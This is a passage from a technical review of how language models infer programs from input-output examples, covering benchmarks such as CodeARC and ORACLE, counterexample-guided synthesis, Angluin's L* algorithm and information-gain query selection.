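New inputs make this kind of recall less likely, and so does translating the functions into C#, as Fu and colleagues did. But the functions are still the same, and a model's prior will favour well-known exercises over equally simple functions that nobody has published. This is a reasonable way to guess, and people do it too, but a score that depends on it is weaker evidence of how well the model would do on functions from a company's old, private software.

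Some newer results may reflect this kind of familiarity. Dong and colleagues gave models examples without names or descriptions, in task groups meant to range from basic data operations to complex algorithms. Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly, solved 57% of the algorithm tasks but only 37% of the basic ones. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 49% and 35%, while Qwen-3.6-Plus did slightly better on the basic tasks. Textbook algorithms may be easier to recognise from their outputs, although the groups could differ in other ways. Dong and colleagues describe writing code from words as mostly reusing familiar patterns, and writing it from examples as discovery. Their main results don't test that contrast because they include no condition with descriptions.

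Contamination can also distort the comparison between descriptions and examples. Most of Fu and colleagues' tasks come from HumanEval, whose descriptions have been online next to their solutions since 2021. If the familiar wording helps a model recall those solutions, its scores with descriptions are too high and the gap looks larger than it should. Paraphrasing the descriptions would show how much the original wording mattered.

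Using functions that don't come from exercise books would address more of the problem. Naik and colleagues' random chains of string replacements are one source. *InductionBench* (2025) also has models infer string transformations from input-output pairs. Someone would still have to write a description of each function to compare examples with natural-language descriptions.

### Tests that fill gaps in a description

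Examples can also contain information that a description lacks. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 difficult tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python problems. Every prompt included a description, and some also included half or all of the unit tests. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, solved 23.6% of the tasks on the first attempt without tests, 42.6% with half of them and 54.7% with all of them. The other models also improved greatly.

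Some of the extra successes came from tests that supplied details the description left open. One task involved reading data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, the models wrote code for ordinary file paths. The tests used addresses beginning with `file://`, and models that saw them wrote code to handle such addresses. In another task, the tests required an exact error message, which the models copied.

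These gains are much larger than the six points in DatalogBench, but the two experiments differ. Li and colleagues scored programs on new inputs, whereas Ben Sghaier and colleagues used the same tests that they had shown in full to the model, so a program could pass by handling only the cases in the prompt. Even when the prompt included only half of the tests, those tests still counted towards the score. BigCodeBench's tests are also often more precise than its descriptions, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues point out, so the tests had more information to add.

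Giving a model more tests sometimes made its code worse. One task required an error if a dictionary was missing from the data. OpenCoder, another open model, got this right when given half of the tests. When given all of them, including one with an empty dictionary, it wrote code that substituted an empty dictionary for a missing one, so the error never occurred.

In two further conditions, the prompt contained the tests along with an instruction not to use them. This hardly changed the scores, and Phi-4 did slightly better, at 56.8%. Researchers who want to measure what a model can do without examples therefore have to remove them from the prompt rather than tell the model to ignore them.

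### Missing information or weak inference

Fu and colleagues' scores make it possible to see where GPT-4o-mini's attempts failed. For every 100 executions, with three initial examples and five attempts in each:

| Result | Examples only | With full description |
|---|---|---|
| No function fitted the initial examples | 51 | 8 |
| At least one fitted, but none matched the target | 23 | 4 |
| At least one matched the target | 26 | 88 |

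The description led to 62 more successes. It reduced failures to fit the examples by 43, and failures after fitting them by 19.

Ambiguity can't explain why a function gets a shown example wrong. The immediate cause of 43 of the 62 points is therefore the model's failure to find a program that fits the examples, and missing information can directly explain at most the other 19.

Better inference wouldn't necessarily recover all 43 points, because some functions are so intricate that no one could infer the rule from three random examples. A model could still fit those examples with special cases, but it would fail at the next step unless later counterexamples gave it enough information.

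Some of the 19 points may also be due to weak inference, since a model can choose an implausible rule when the examples clearly suggest a better one. Missing information doesn't explain every failure. With three initial examples and before any feedback, GPT-4o-mini found the function in at least 36 executions where DeepSeek-Coder, given the same information, didn't. A few of these successes may have been lucky guesses.

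For stronger models, ambiguity in the examples probably accounts for a larger share of the failures. On CodeARC, o3-mini's first programs fit the examples but failed the checker almost as often as they failed the examples. CodeARC has no version with full descriptions, so we can't tell how many of those problems o3-mini would have solved with a description.

An experiment could separate the two causes by using functions written after the models' training and giving each model four kinds of prompt:

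1. A description without examples, to check that the model can write the function.
2. A few random examples.
3. The same examples with the description.
4. The same examples with further ones that exclude the likely wrong answers. To find them, the researchers would collect wrong programs that fit the original examples, from as many models as possible, and add inputs on which those programs fail until none of them is left.

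The fourth prompt supplies most of the missing information through examples instead of words. Suppose a model scores 26% with the second prompt and 88% with the third. A score near 88% with the fourth would mean that the original examples were too ambiguous. A score near 26% would mean that the model failed to find the rule even when the examples ruled out the main alternatives. Testing another group of prompts with the same number of examples as the fourth, but chosen at random, would show whether the choice of examples mattered or only their number.

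## Letting the model choose which inputs to test

In the C# experiment by Fu and colleagues, the checker picked every new example and the model only wrote code. In CodeARC, the Python benchmark by Wei and colleagues, the model can also request the target function's output on any input and choose when to submit a program to the checker.

The first of these can help a lot. In the three-integer task, a model could rule out three wrong rules at once by requesting the output for (1, 2, 5), but it would have to choose that input itself.

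### Membership and equivalence queries

In learning theory, a learner makes a membership query when it chooses an input and asks for the target function's output. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete program and receives either acceptance or a counterexample. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) describes the exchange as a game between a learner and a teacher, which ends when the teacher accepts.

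In 1987, the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied how to learn yes/no functions on strings that a finite automaton can compute. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one letter at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. *Active Learning of Upward-Closed Sets of Words* (2025) recounts her proof that a learner can always find the smallest correct automaton with the help of a "minimally adequate teacher", one who answers both kinds of query.

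Her algorithm, L*, keeps a table of strings and the teacher's answers. Suppose the hidden automaton accepts strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's is divisible by three:

1. The learner asks about the empty string, "a" and "b". The answers are yes, no and yes, so it needs at least two states. It also asks about "aa" and "ab", and both answers are no.
2. The simplest automaton that fits these answers accepts strings without any a's. The learner submits it in an equivalence query.
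3. The teacher returns the counterexample "aaa", which the hidden automaton accepts.
4. The learner adds "aaa" and its beginnings, "a" and "aa", to the table. It had treated "a" and "aa" as the same state, because both got a no. But one more "a" turns the first into "aa", which is a no, and the second into "aaa", which is a yes. They must be different states.
5. After a few more membership queries, the learner submits an automaton with three states, and the teacher accepts it.

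According to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

An equivalence query can reveal something that would take many membership queries to find. If a function returns true for a single four-digit code and false for everything else, trying codes one by one takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If the learner instead submits a program that always returns false, it gets the code back immediately, because the code is the only counterexample.

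When the target is a Python function, a membership query returns the function's whole output, which usually carries more information than a yes or no. The teacher also becomes fallible, because software can determine for certain whether two finite automata agree on every string, but no checker can do this for arbitrary programs. Other researchers have reversed the roles and used language models as the teacher, as *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) mentions.

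### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a method for generating programs that uses only equivalence queries. It alternates between a solver that proposes a program and a verifier that looks for an input on which the program fails. Chan and Cotterell trace the method to Armando Solar-Lezama's 2008 thesis on sketching, in which a programmer writes most of a program and leaves holes for software to fill.

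For example, in the sketch `x * A + B`, A and B can each be any whole number from 0 to 15, which gives 256 candidate programs. The result must match a reference program that computes 2x + 3. The first example, 0 → 3, forces B to be 3 but allows all 16 values of A, so the solver might pick A = 0. The verifier then returns the counterexample 1 → 5, which only A = 2 fits. The verifier finds no further counterexamples, so two examples were enough to choose among the 256 programs.

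The experiment by Fu and colleagues uses the same loop with a language model in place of the solver. A CEGIS solver proposes only programs that fit every example so far, but a language model may revise its program to fit the newest example and break an earlier one. This was the most common failure in the experiment.

### CodeARC's protocol

CodeARC adds membership queries to the loop. With the budgets that Wei and colleagues used for their main results, a task runs as follows:

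1. The model receives ten initial examples. The prompt sets two goals: first to get the function exactly right, and second to use few requests and few submissions.
2. The model either requests outputs for inputs of its choice or submits a program. It may observe 30 examples in total, so it has 20 requests, which it can make in batches.
3. After a request, the reference code supplies the outputs, and the process returns to step 2.
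4. After a submission, the checker searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, the task is solved.
5. If the first submission fails, the model sees one counterexample, together with the correct output and its own program's output. It can use any remaining requests before it submits again.
6. If the second submission fails, the task is lost.

The model therefore gets at most one useful counterexample. Wei and colleagues chose these limits partly to keep down costs and running time.

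The duplicate-checking task described earlier, where the reference code crashed on a list inside a list, also shows how a model can waste its requests. The model requested ten outputs before its first submission, and all ten matched the rule "true if there are no duplicates". One of the inputs was `[(1,), (2,), (1,)]`, a list of tuples. Python sets can contain tuples but not lists, so if the model had tried `[[1], [2], [1]]` instead, it would have discovered the `TypeError` without losing a submission.

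### Scores for 18 models

Wei and colleagues tested 18 models released between late 2023 and early 2025. These are eight of them, on the version of the tasks without meaningful function names:

| Model | Solved | Examples observed (of 30) | Submissions (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8% | 29.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.5% | 27.9 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26.7% | 26.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 25.2 | 1.8 |
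| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 24.6 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| o1-mini | 47.7% | 21.5 | 1.6 |
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 16.0 | 1.6 |

The top three models all reason at length before they answer, but that alone wasn't enough to do well. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, solved only 15.4%, slightly less than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Better models also used fewer examples. On average, o3-mini requested 6 outputs and Llama-3.2-3B requested 19. These averages don't show that requesting fewer outputs is a better strategy, since a model that solves a task early can stop. But a shortage of examples doesn't explain the weakest model's failures, because it used nearly all the examples it was allowed and still failed 95% of the tasks.

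No model released after 2025 has a published CodeARC score. The newest scores come from Chan and Cotterell, who ran the benchmark in 2026 on six small open models, the most recent of which was Olmo 3. Qwen2.5-32B did best of the six under CodeARC's own protocol, with 29.9%. The highest published score is still o3-mini's 52.7% from early 2025, which current models would very probably beat.

Chan and Cotterell also reduced the number of initial examples from ten to one but kept the overall limit of 30. Qwen2.5-7B solved 14.8% of the tasks when it started with one example and 15.6% when it started with ten, a difference within the margin of error. The difference was larger for Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 25.0% with one initial example and 29.9% with ten. The smaller model apparently got little out of the nine additional examples, much like the weakest models in the C# experiment.

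Second, their results suggest that scores at the bottom of the table may not be very stable. They report that they reproduced Wei and colleagues' figures for the models tested in both papers, and for two models the match is close. But Llama-3.2-3B scored 12.5% in their runs and 4.8% in Wei and colleagues'. When Olmo 3 started with one example, it submitted an average of 0.9 programs per task, so it submitted nothing in at least a tenth of its runs.

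### Twenty requests against one counterexample

Wei and colleagues also varied the limit on examples. With a limit of ten, the initial examples use up the whole budget and the model can't request any outputs. These scores are averages over the versions with and without function names:

| Examples allowed | Outputs the model can request | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 43.7% | 51.3% |
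| 20 | 10 | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| 30 | 20 | 50.5% | 56.1% |

Twenty requests added 4.8 percentage points for o3-mini and 6.8 for o1-mini. Nearly all of o1-mini's gain came from the first ten.

The second submission helped more. With the full budget, o3-mini's first program was right for 38.9% of the tasks and its final score was 56.1%, so the second submission added about 17 points and solved 28% of the tasks on which the first had failed. Some of that gain could be due to outputs the model requested between the two submissions. But o3-mini also reached 51.3% with no requests at all. If requests didn't make its first programs worse, at most 38.9% of them were right in that setting too, so one counterexample and a second try added at least 12 points on their own.

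This fits the earlier point that inputs a model picks for itself may only confirm its guess, which a counterexample never does.

In a separate test with four models, scores rose as Wei and colleagues allowed more submissions. They take this as evidence that counterexamples help the models improve their programs. But part of the rise comes from having more attempts, as with pass@k. A task counts as solved once any submission passes, so more submissions would help even a model that ignored the counterexamples and wrote a fresh guess each time. A control in which the models were told only that their program was wrong would show how much the counterexamples contribute.

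Someone reverse engineering a program from only its executable can make as many membership queries as they like, but they can't run the same checker, because Mokav requires the source code of both programs. The checker helped o3-mini most, and that help is harder to get outside the benchmark.

### Training on a teacher that knows the answer

Wei and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose inputs. They started with 50 functions that weren't in the benchmark and had GPT-4o write thousands of similar ones. After removing duplicates and code that didn't run, they had 5,405 left. GPT-4o then worked through these tasks as if it were being tested, except that it could see the hidden function. The researchers instructed it to request informative outputs, explain each request, and write the program only when the examples justified it. They then trained Llama on the resulting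 conversations without showing it the hidden code.

Letting the model choose the inputs helped much less on tasks without function names. The score rose from 13.7% to 15.0%, or about 14 more tasks out of 1,114, which could be chance. The headline gain of 31% is relative and comes from the version with names.

One possible reason for the weak result is that the teacher, GPT-4o, never had to search for the rule. Wei and colleagues gave it the hidden code because it often couldn't solve the tasks, or even make useful requests, without it. A model that knows the rule can request outputs that illustrate it, but the student has to find inputs that distinguish between several possible rules without knowing which is right.

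### Why feedback did more here than in the C# experiment

In the C# experiment, feedback after the first round rescued 18% of the cases that GPT-4o-mini could still win, and almost none for the four weakest models. On CodeARC, o3-mini rescued 28% with a single revision. The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | C# experiment | CodeARC |
|---|---|---|
| New examples chosen by | The checker | The model, plus one counterexample |
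| Submissions | Up to 5 | Up to 2 |
| Program gets a shown example wrong | The attempt ends | The model loses one submission |
| Feedback includes the model's wrong output | No | Yes |
| Argument types given | Yes | No |
| Strongest model | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |

The freedom to choose inputs explains little of the difference, since o3-mini did nearly as well without it.

The stopping rule probably explains more. Of o3-mini's 1,362 failed first programs, 722 got at least one initial example wrong. The rules of the C# experiment would have ended those tasks there, and they make up more than half of the tasks that o3-mini got to retry. Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the tasks it later solved came from this group, so the size of the effect is unknown.

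The results also depend on the model. Three of the 18 models, Llama-3.2-3B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3.1-8B, solved on average less than 17% of the tasks across the two versions, even with both submissions combined. o3-mini gained more than that from its second submission alone. So a weak model gains less from the same rules, which fits the results of the C# experiment.

The effects of the remaining differences can't be separated, because no one has varied them one at a time. Showing the model its own wrong output may save it some work, and Python may be easier than C#. Both tests included GPT-4o-mini, so its success rate on the first CodeARC submission would help compare them, but the paper gives that figure only for o3-mini. Running o3-mini or a newer model under the C# rules would be even more useful.

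### Learning regular expressions from counterexamples

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, June 2026) isolates the value of counterexamples more cleanly. Models had to write a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings, after seeing strings labelled as matching or not matching. For example, `ab*` matches an "a" followed by any number of b's, including none.

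This is Angluin's setting without membership queries. Every regular expression corresponds to a finite automaton, so the checker can determine with certainty whether the model's pattern is equivalent to the hidden one. It can also build an automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the two patterns disagree, and it takes its counterexamples from those strings. The checker's acceptance of a pattern therefore proves equivalence, which acceptance in CodeARC never does.

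Liu and colleagues compared three ways of learning:

- With random strings, the model starts with 3 labelled strings and gets larger random samples, up to 3,000 strings, until it succeeds or the limit is reached.
- With counterexamples, it starts with at most 8 strings and then has up to 12 rounds, each of which can add up to 250 counterexamples.
- In the full version, the model also explains what was wrong with its last pattern, and if a new pattern is invalid or gets a known string wrong, it has three chances to repair it.

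A pattern's difficulty depends mostly on how deeply its stars are nested. `(ab*)*` has a star inside a star, so its depth is 2. On the hardest patterns in a simple syntax, with a depth of 4, the open model gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 3.2% of runs with random strings, 23.8% with counterexamples and 38.1% with the full version. On the hardest patterns in a richer syntax closer to everyday use, the success rates were 38.9%, 68.5% and 74.1%.

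The model got repeated attempts and growing sets of strings in every condition, so extra attempts alone can't explain the difference. The conditions differed mainly in whether the new strings exposed an error in the latest pattern.

Grouping similar counterexamples also helped. Liu and colleagues used `S[0-9]#run`, for example, to represent the ten strings from `S0#run` to `S9#run`. At a depth of 2, the full version succeeded in 85.7% of runs with grouped counterexamples and 47.6% with ordinary ones. A group shows the model which parts of a string are irrelevant to its mistake, which it would otherwise have to infer from many separate cases.

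Liu and colleagues also tested other models on patterns with a depth of 3:

| Model | Random strings | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning effort | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 75.0% | 85.7% |

Each figure comes from about 20 runs, so differences of 5 or 10 points mean little. But with random strings, GPT-5.4 went from 14.3% to 75.0% when allowed to reason longer, a larger gain than any model got from counterexamples. At a depth of 4 with the full version, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting succeeded in 85.7% of runs, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b.

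These results weaken the view that language models in general can't use supplied counterexamples. They also support the suspicion about the stopping rule. Without the repair step, gpt-oss-120b's success rate at a depth of 3 fell from 76.2% to 66.7%, and the C# experiment's stopping rule would have ended many of those runs at the first broken example. But a Python function can do far more than a regular expression, and the patterns were small, with automata of three to nine states. If membership queries were added, Angluin's algorithm would learn every one of them exactly, without a language model.

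### Choosing inputs for a black box

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how well models choose inputs. It presents ORACLE, a benchmark of 96 hidden systems of six kinds: algorithms, logic circuits, moving objects, ciphers, puzzles and opponents in simple games. The model has 10 or 20 turns to try inputs, then must answer questions about new cases, such as how a cipher would encode a given word. It never writes a program, so ORACLE tests whether the model has understood the system without also testing whether it can express that understanding in code.

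OpenAI's o3 did best overall in the tests, which ran in July and August 2025. It got more than 70% of the answers right on most of the easy systems and about 40% on most of the hard ones.

Yin and colleagues then tested whether models use each result to plan their next input. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini chose ten inputs, seeing the results either after each input or only after all ten. A model that adapts should do better when it sees each result immediately, but on circuits and ciphers, all three did about equally well in both conditions. Instructing models to reflect on earlier results and explore efficiently made no consistent difference either.

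One published case uses a circuit with eight input wires, based on XOR. The XOR of two wires is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so it differs from OR only when both are 1. With immediate feedback, o4-mini first tried all zeros and then switched on one wire at a time. Only one of its ten inputs had two wires on, and the model got every test question wrong.

The three models Yin and colleagues tested didn't benefit from feedback on these tasks, and the researchers conclude that models can't adapt their strategy to it. But adapting may not have helped much on these tasks. In the researchers' own analysis of how few inputs a perfect learner would need, the plan for simple circuits is a fixed list: all zeros, then each wire alone. If a fixed list works almost as well as an adaptive plan, even an excellent learner would score about the same in both conditions. A fairer test would use systems where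 the best second input depends heavily on the first answer.

They also conclude that more turns usually don't help much, but on easy circuits, o3's score rose from 24% with 5 turns to 72% with 30, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 30% to 88%. Some of that gain came from a second try at each question, which the models got only in the longer version. On easy ciphers, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 6.8%.

Students from mathematics, physics and computer science departments took parts of the same test. With ten turns, they got every question about the easy ciphers right, while the best model got 64% right. They also did better on most other kinds of system, but worse on algorithms, where they scored 3% on two hard examples and the best model scored 53%. The human samples were small, so these figures are rough.

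The clearest examples of badly chosen inputs come from ciphers. If a cipher always replaces a given letter with the same other letter, one message containing the whole alphabet reveals every substitution. Yin and colleagues found that, when given ciphers, leading models commonly used all of their 10 or 20 turns to enter one letter at a time.

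## Which examples tell the model most

Ordinary functions, like ciphers, have some inputs that reveal far more than others. In the C# experiment, each task had five random sets of initial examples, so Fu and colleagues could check how much the choice of set affected the score. For the two best models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder, they calculated the variance (a measure of spread around the average) of each function's five pass@5 scores, one per set, leaving out functions that the model never solved. For a large share of the rest, the variance was below 0.05, so the choice of set hardly mattered. A second, smaller group had variances between 0.15 and 0.2. A function that a model always solves from one set and never from the other four has a variance of 0.16, so for some of these functions, success may have depended on getting one particular set.

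Some of that spread is luck, since each score comes from only ten attempts by the model. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success whatever the examples, a set scores 0 when no attempt succeeds, 0.5 when one does and 0.78 when two do. Luck alone would then give the five scores an average variance of about 0.09.

Fu and colleagues also looked for single examples with a large effect. For each example that appeared in more than one of a function's sets, they compared the average score of the sets that contained it with the average of the sets that didn't. The two averages were almost equal for most examples, but they differed by about 0.25 for a considerable number and by more than 0.4 for about ten.

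These figures are weak evidence that the examples caused the higher scores. With five sets, the comparison may be between two sets and three, and other examples in the two sets could be the real reason. Chance can also produce such differences. If every attempt again has a 10% chance of success, the average of two sets beats the average of the other three by more than 0.4 about 9% of the time, so checking enough examples will turn up some like this. Random sets also rarely share an input unless the function has few possible inputs. In the three-integer task, the chance that any triple appears in two of the five sets is only about 10%, so the ten striking examples probably come from an unusual group of functions. Swapping one example while keeping the rest of the set the same would test the effect directly.

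The order of the examples may also matter, although it carries no information about the function. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) studies an earlier experiment in which people saw members of a hidden set of numbers one at a time. When the numbers came in the order 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, people settled on something like "numbers around 30" and kept to it, although the later numbers suggested multiples of 3. When 31 came near the end, they settled on multiples of 3 and ignored the 31. A language model that commits to a wrong rule in the first round may get stuck similarly, but Fu and colleagues didn't vary the order.

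### How much an example is worth

There is a standard way to calculate how useful an input is before anyone knows its output. Take the three-integer task after its first three examples, and suppose that the four rules from the beginning of this reference are the only candidates and are equally likely. Here is what each rule returns for three new inputs:

| Rule | (2, 3, 4) | (1, 1, 5) | (2, 2, 4) |
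|---|---|---|---|
| Third equals sum of first two (target) | false | false | true |
| First two sum to at most the third | false | true | true |
| Strictly increasing | true | false | false |
| First number is 1 | false | true | false |

An answer that had probability $p$ provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so a surprising answer is worth more than an expected one. For (2, 3, 4), three of the four rules return false. That answer has probability 3/4 and is worth only 0.42 bits, while "true" has probability 1/4 and is worth 2. On average, the input provides

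$$\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

This average is the expected information gain. The input (1, 1, 5) splits the four rules two against two, so either answer provides exactly 1 bit. Identifying one rule out of four takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so one yes/no answer is not guaranteed to be enough. The inputs (1, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4) are enough together, because each rule gives a different pair of answers.

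A teacher, who already knows the target, should show the earlier example (1, 2, 5), because the answer "false" rules out all three of the target's rivals at once. A learner can't count on that answer. To the learner, "true" is three times as likely and rules out only one rule, so the input gives 0.81 bits of information on average, the same as (2, 3, 4). The learner should therefore request (1, 1, 5) instead.

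The general formula for an input $x$ is

$$\text{gain}(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(y \mid x)},$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the total probability of the candidate programs that return $y$ on that input. It equals the uncertainty about the program before the answer minus the average uncertainty afterwards. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, summarise the result as advice to pick the question about whose answer one knows least.

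An example can give the model more than 1 bit of information when the function has many possible outputs. If four candidate programs return four different strings for the same input, the correct output identifies the right program. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) proves that when all candidates are equally likely, the best question with a given number of possible answers splits the candidates into equal groups.

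Picking the best input one step at a time doesn't always give the shortest sequence of questions. Tiwari and colleagues show that finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. The calculation also covers only rules that someone has thought of. An omitted rule such as "equals the sum unless the first number is 17" gives the same answers as the target for every input in the table.

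### Chan and Cotterell's algorithm

A Python function has infinitely many candidate programs, so the calculation needs a manageable sample of them. Chan and Cotterell take the sample from a language model. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 64 test inputs. They serve both as the pool of inputs to choose from and as the test of whether two programs behave alike.
2. Show the language model the initial examples and sample 64 programs.
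3. Give each program a weight. Programs that get a shown example wrong get 0. The others start out equal, so a behaviour that the model writes often has a large total weight.
4. Run the programs on the test inputs and put those with identical outputs into one group.
5. If one group holds more than half of the total weight, stop and return a program from it.
6. Otherwise, pick the test input with the largest expected information gain and get its output from the reference code.
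7. Set the weight of every program that returns something else to 0, and go back to step 5. If too few programs remain, first sample new ones with all the examples in the prompt, then weight and group them.

The weights of new samples need correcting, because the longer prompt makes some programs more likely than the first prompt did. If a program has become ten times as likely, each copy of it counts a tenth as much. This correction keeps the program prior the same, so new examples only remove programs that don't fit.

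Suppose that, in the three-integer task, 30 of the 64 programs check for strictly increasing numbers, 16 for "at most", 10 for the exact sum and 8 for a first number of 1. The largest group has 47% of the weight, so the algorithm needs a query. With these weights, the best input is (2, 3, 4), because it separates the 30 from the other 34. The answer is false, which eliminates the 30. The "at most" group now has 16 of the remaining 34 programs, again 47%, so the algorithm needs another query. An input such as (2, 3, 9) separates this group from the rest, and the answer is again false. The exact sum now has 10 of the 18 remaining programs, or 56%, and the algorithm correctly returns it.

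But if the model had written 8 programs for the exact sum and 10 for "the first number is 1", the algorithm would have returned "the first number is 1" after the same two answers, without testing that rule against the exact sum.

### A limit on the number of queries

Chan and Cotterell prove that the number of queries $T$ satisfies

$$T \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

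Here $p$ is the share of the prior weight held by the target's group before the first query, and $\gamma$ is the minimum number of bits that any answer provides. The brackets mean rounding down. With four equally likely rules, (2, 3, 4) guarantees only 0.42 bits, because the answer may be the expected one, while (1, 1, 5) guarantees 1 bit.

An answer worth at least $\gamma$ bits had a probability of at most $2^{-\gamma}$, so the programs consistent with it had at most that share of the total weight. Rescaling their weights to sum to 1 multiplies the target's share by at least $2^\gamma$. If the target starts with a share of one in a thousand and every answer is worth at least 1 bit, its share at least doubles with each query and passes one half after at most nine queries.

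The bound holds only if $\gamma$ is above zero and the target's group starts with at most half the weight. It also assumes exact weights over all possible programs, which 64 samples can only approximate. But it applies to any method of choosing inputs from the test sample, not just to picking the input with the largest expected gain.

As the required accuracy rises, the algorithm needs fewer additional queries than random testing does. Ruling out programs that are wrong on 1% of inputs still takes hundreds of test inputs, but the algorithm needs the correct outputs for only a few of them, which helps when a person has to supply those outputs.

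The bound limits how long the algorithm runs but doesn't guarantee a correct result. Under the same assumption of exact weights, the algorithm returns the wrong group exactly when another group that fits all the answers has more prior weight than the target's group.

### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell compared the algorithm with CodeARC's own agent, in which the model picks its inputs and decides when to submit. They used the version of the benchmark without function names and ran it with one initial example and with ten:

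| Model | Agent, 1 example | Algorithm, 1 example | Agent, 10 examples | Algorithm, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

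Five of the six models did better with the algorithm, by up to 22 percentage points. The algorithm also usually needed fewer examples. The largest reduction was for Qwen2.5-7B with one initial example, from an average of 19.5 examples to 9.0. The agent had an advantage over the algorithm because it could submit a second program after seeing a counterexample to the first.

The gain of 22 points is for Olmo 3, whose results as an agent were poor partly because it often submitted nothing. The algorithm also calls the model 32 to 78 times per task, compared with 5 to 10 for the agent. To see how much the extra sampling contributed, Chan and Cotterell sampled 112 programs per task, about as many as the algorithm uses, and returned one from the largest group that fitted the single initial example, without making any queries. For Olmo 3 this solved 16.0% of the tasks, so sampling accounts for a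 little over half of its gain with one initial example. For Qwen2.5-32B it solved 22.4%, less than the agent, so that model's gain depended on the queries.

The same control helps explain the exception, Ministral-8B. With 112 programs and no queries, it solved 14.8% of the tasks, far below its 23.9% as an agent. Adding the queries raised its score slightly, so the problem seems to be the programs it wrote for the algorithm, not the choice of inputs.

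The results with a single initial example look slightly too good because the language model that generated the test inputs was given all ten of the benchmark's initial examples, even when the model being tested was given only one. Regenerating these inputs from that one example changed accuracy by at most 2 points for five models, but Qwen2.5-32B fell from 34.2% to 28.0%, which was still above the agent's score.

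### Better inputs saved queries

Chan and Cotterell also replaced the rule for choosing inputs and left the rest of the algorithm alone. One alternative picked the input for which the sampled programs gave the most different outputs, another picked the input that looked least like earlier ones, and a third picked at random.

Queries chosen by expected information gain were certain to provide 0.70 to 0.99 bits on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for random inputs and inputs chosen to look different. But this saved only about one example per run compared with random choice, and accuracy hardly changed, with the four rules differing by at most 6 points for any given model. With Qwen2.5-32B, random inputs did slightly better than expected information gain, at 35.3% against 33.5%, although the difference could be due to chance.

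Saving one example is a meaningful reduction because runs that returned a program used fewer than three on average, including the initial one. The overall averages are much higher, apparently because they include runs that never found a fitting program, each counted as using the full budget of 30.

Accuracy barely changed because it depended mostly on whether the model had written a correct program at all. When the samples included one, any of the four rules usually led to it within a few queries. Otherwise, no input could help unless the next batch of samples contained a correct program.

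Kobalczyk and colleagues did find that better questions raised accuracy. They used 48 problems each from HumanEval and APPS, with the descriptions included, and obtained four further examples or yes/no answers for each problem. Choosing questions by sampling candidate programs and calculating the information gain led to more accurate code than having the model propose a question directly. This result is compatible with Chan and Cotterell's. When the number of questions is fixed, better ones give the model more information. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm stops as soon as its confidence is high enough, so better questions mostly make it stop earlier.

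Kobalczyk and colleagues also found a smaller benefit for the more capable models they tested, the best of which was GPT-4o-mini. Current models may therefore gain less from having software choose their inputs.

### Confident in the wrong function

Many runs stopped at a wrong program because the program prior gave that program too much weight. To measure this overconfidence, Chan and Cotterell compared the largest group of programs' share of the weight before any query with how often that group was right. If the prior were well calibrated, groups with 80% of the weight would be right about 80% of the time. For every model, they were right far less often.

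Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it can make the algorithm stop asking questions too early. In the three-integer task, if 33 of the 64 programs had checked for strictly increasing numbers, the algorithm would have returned one of them without making any queries, even though one input could have exposed the mistake. Of the 2,426 runs for which Chan and Cotterell compared the number of queries with their bound, 77% stopped after one query.

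The algorithm stops once one group of programs has more than half the weight, so even a perfectly calibrated prior would guarantee only that the returned program is right more than half the time. Stopping at 95% instead would take more queries and catch some of the errors. It wouldn't help when every sampled program that fits the examples belongs to the same wrong group, because that group already has 100% of the weight.

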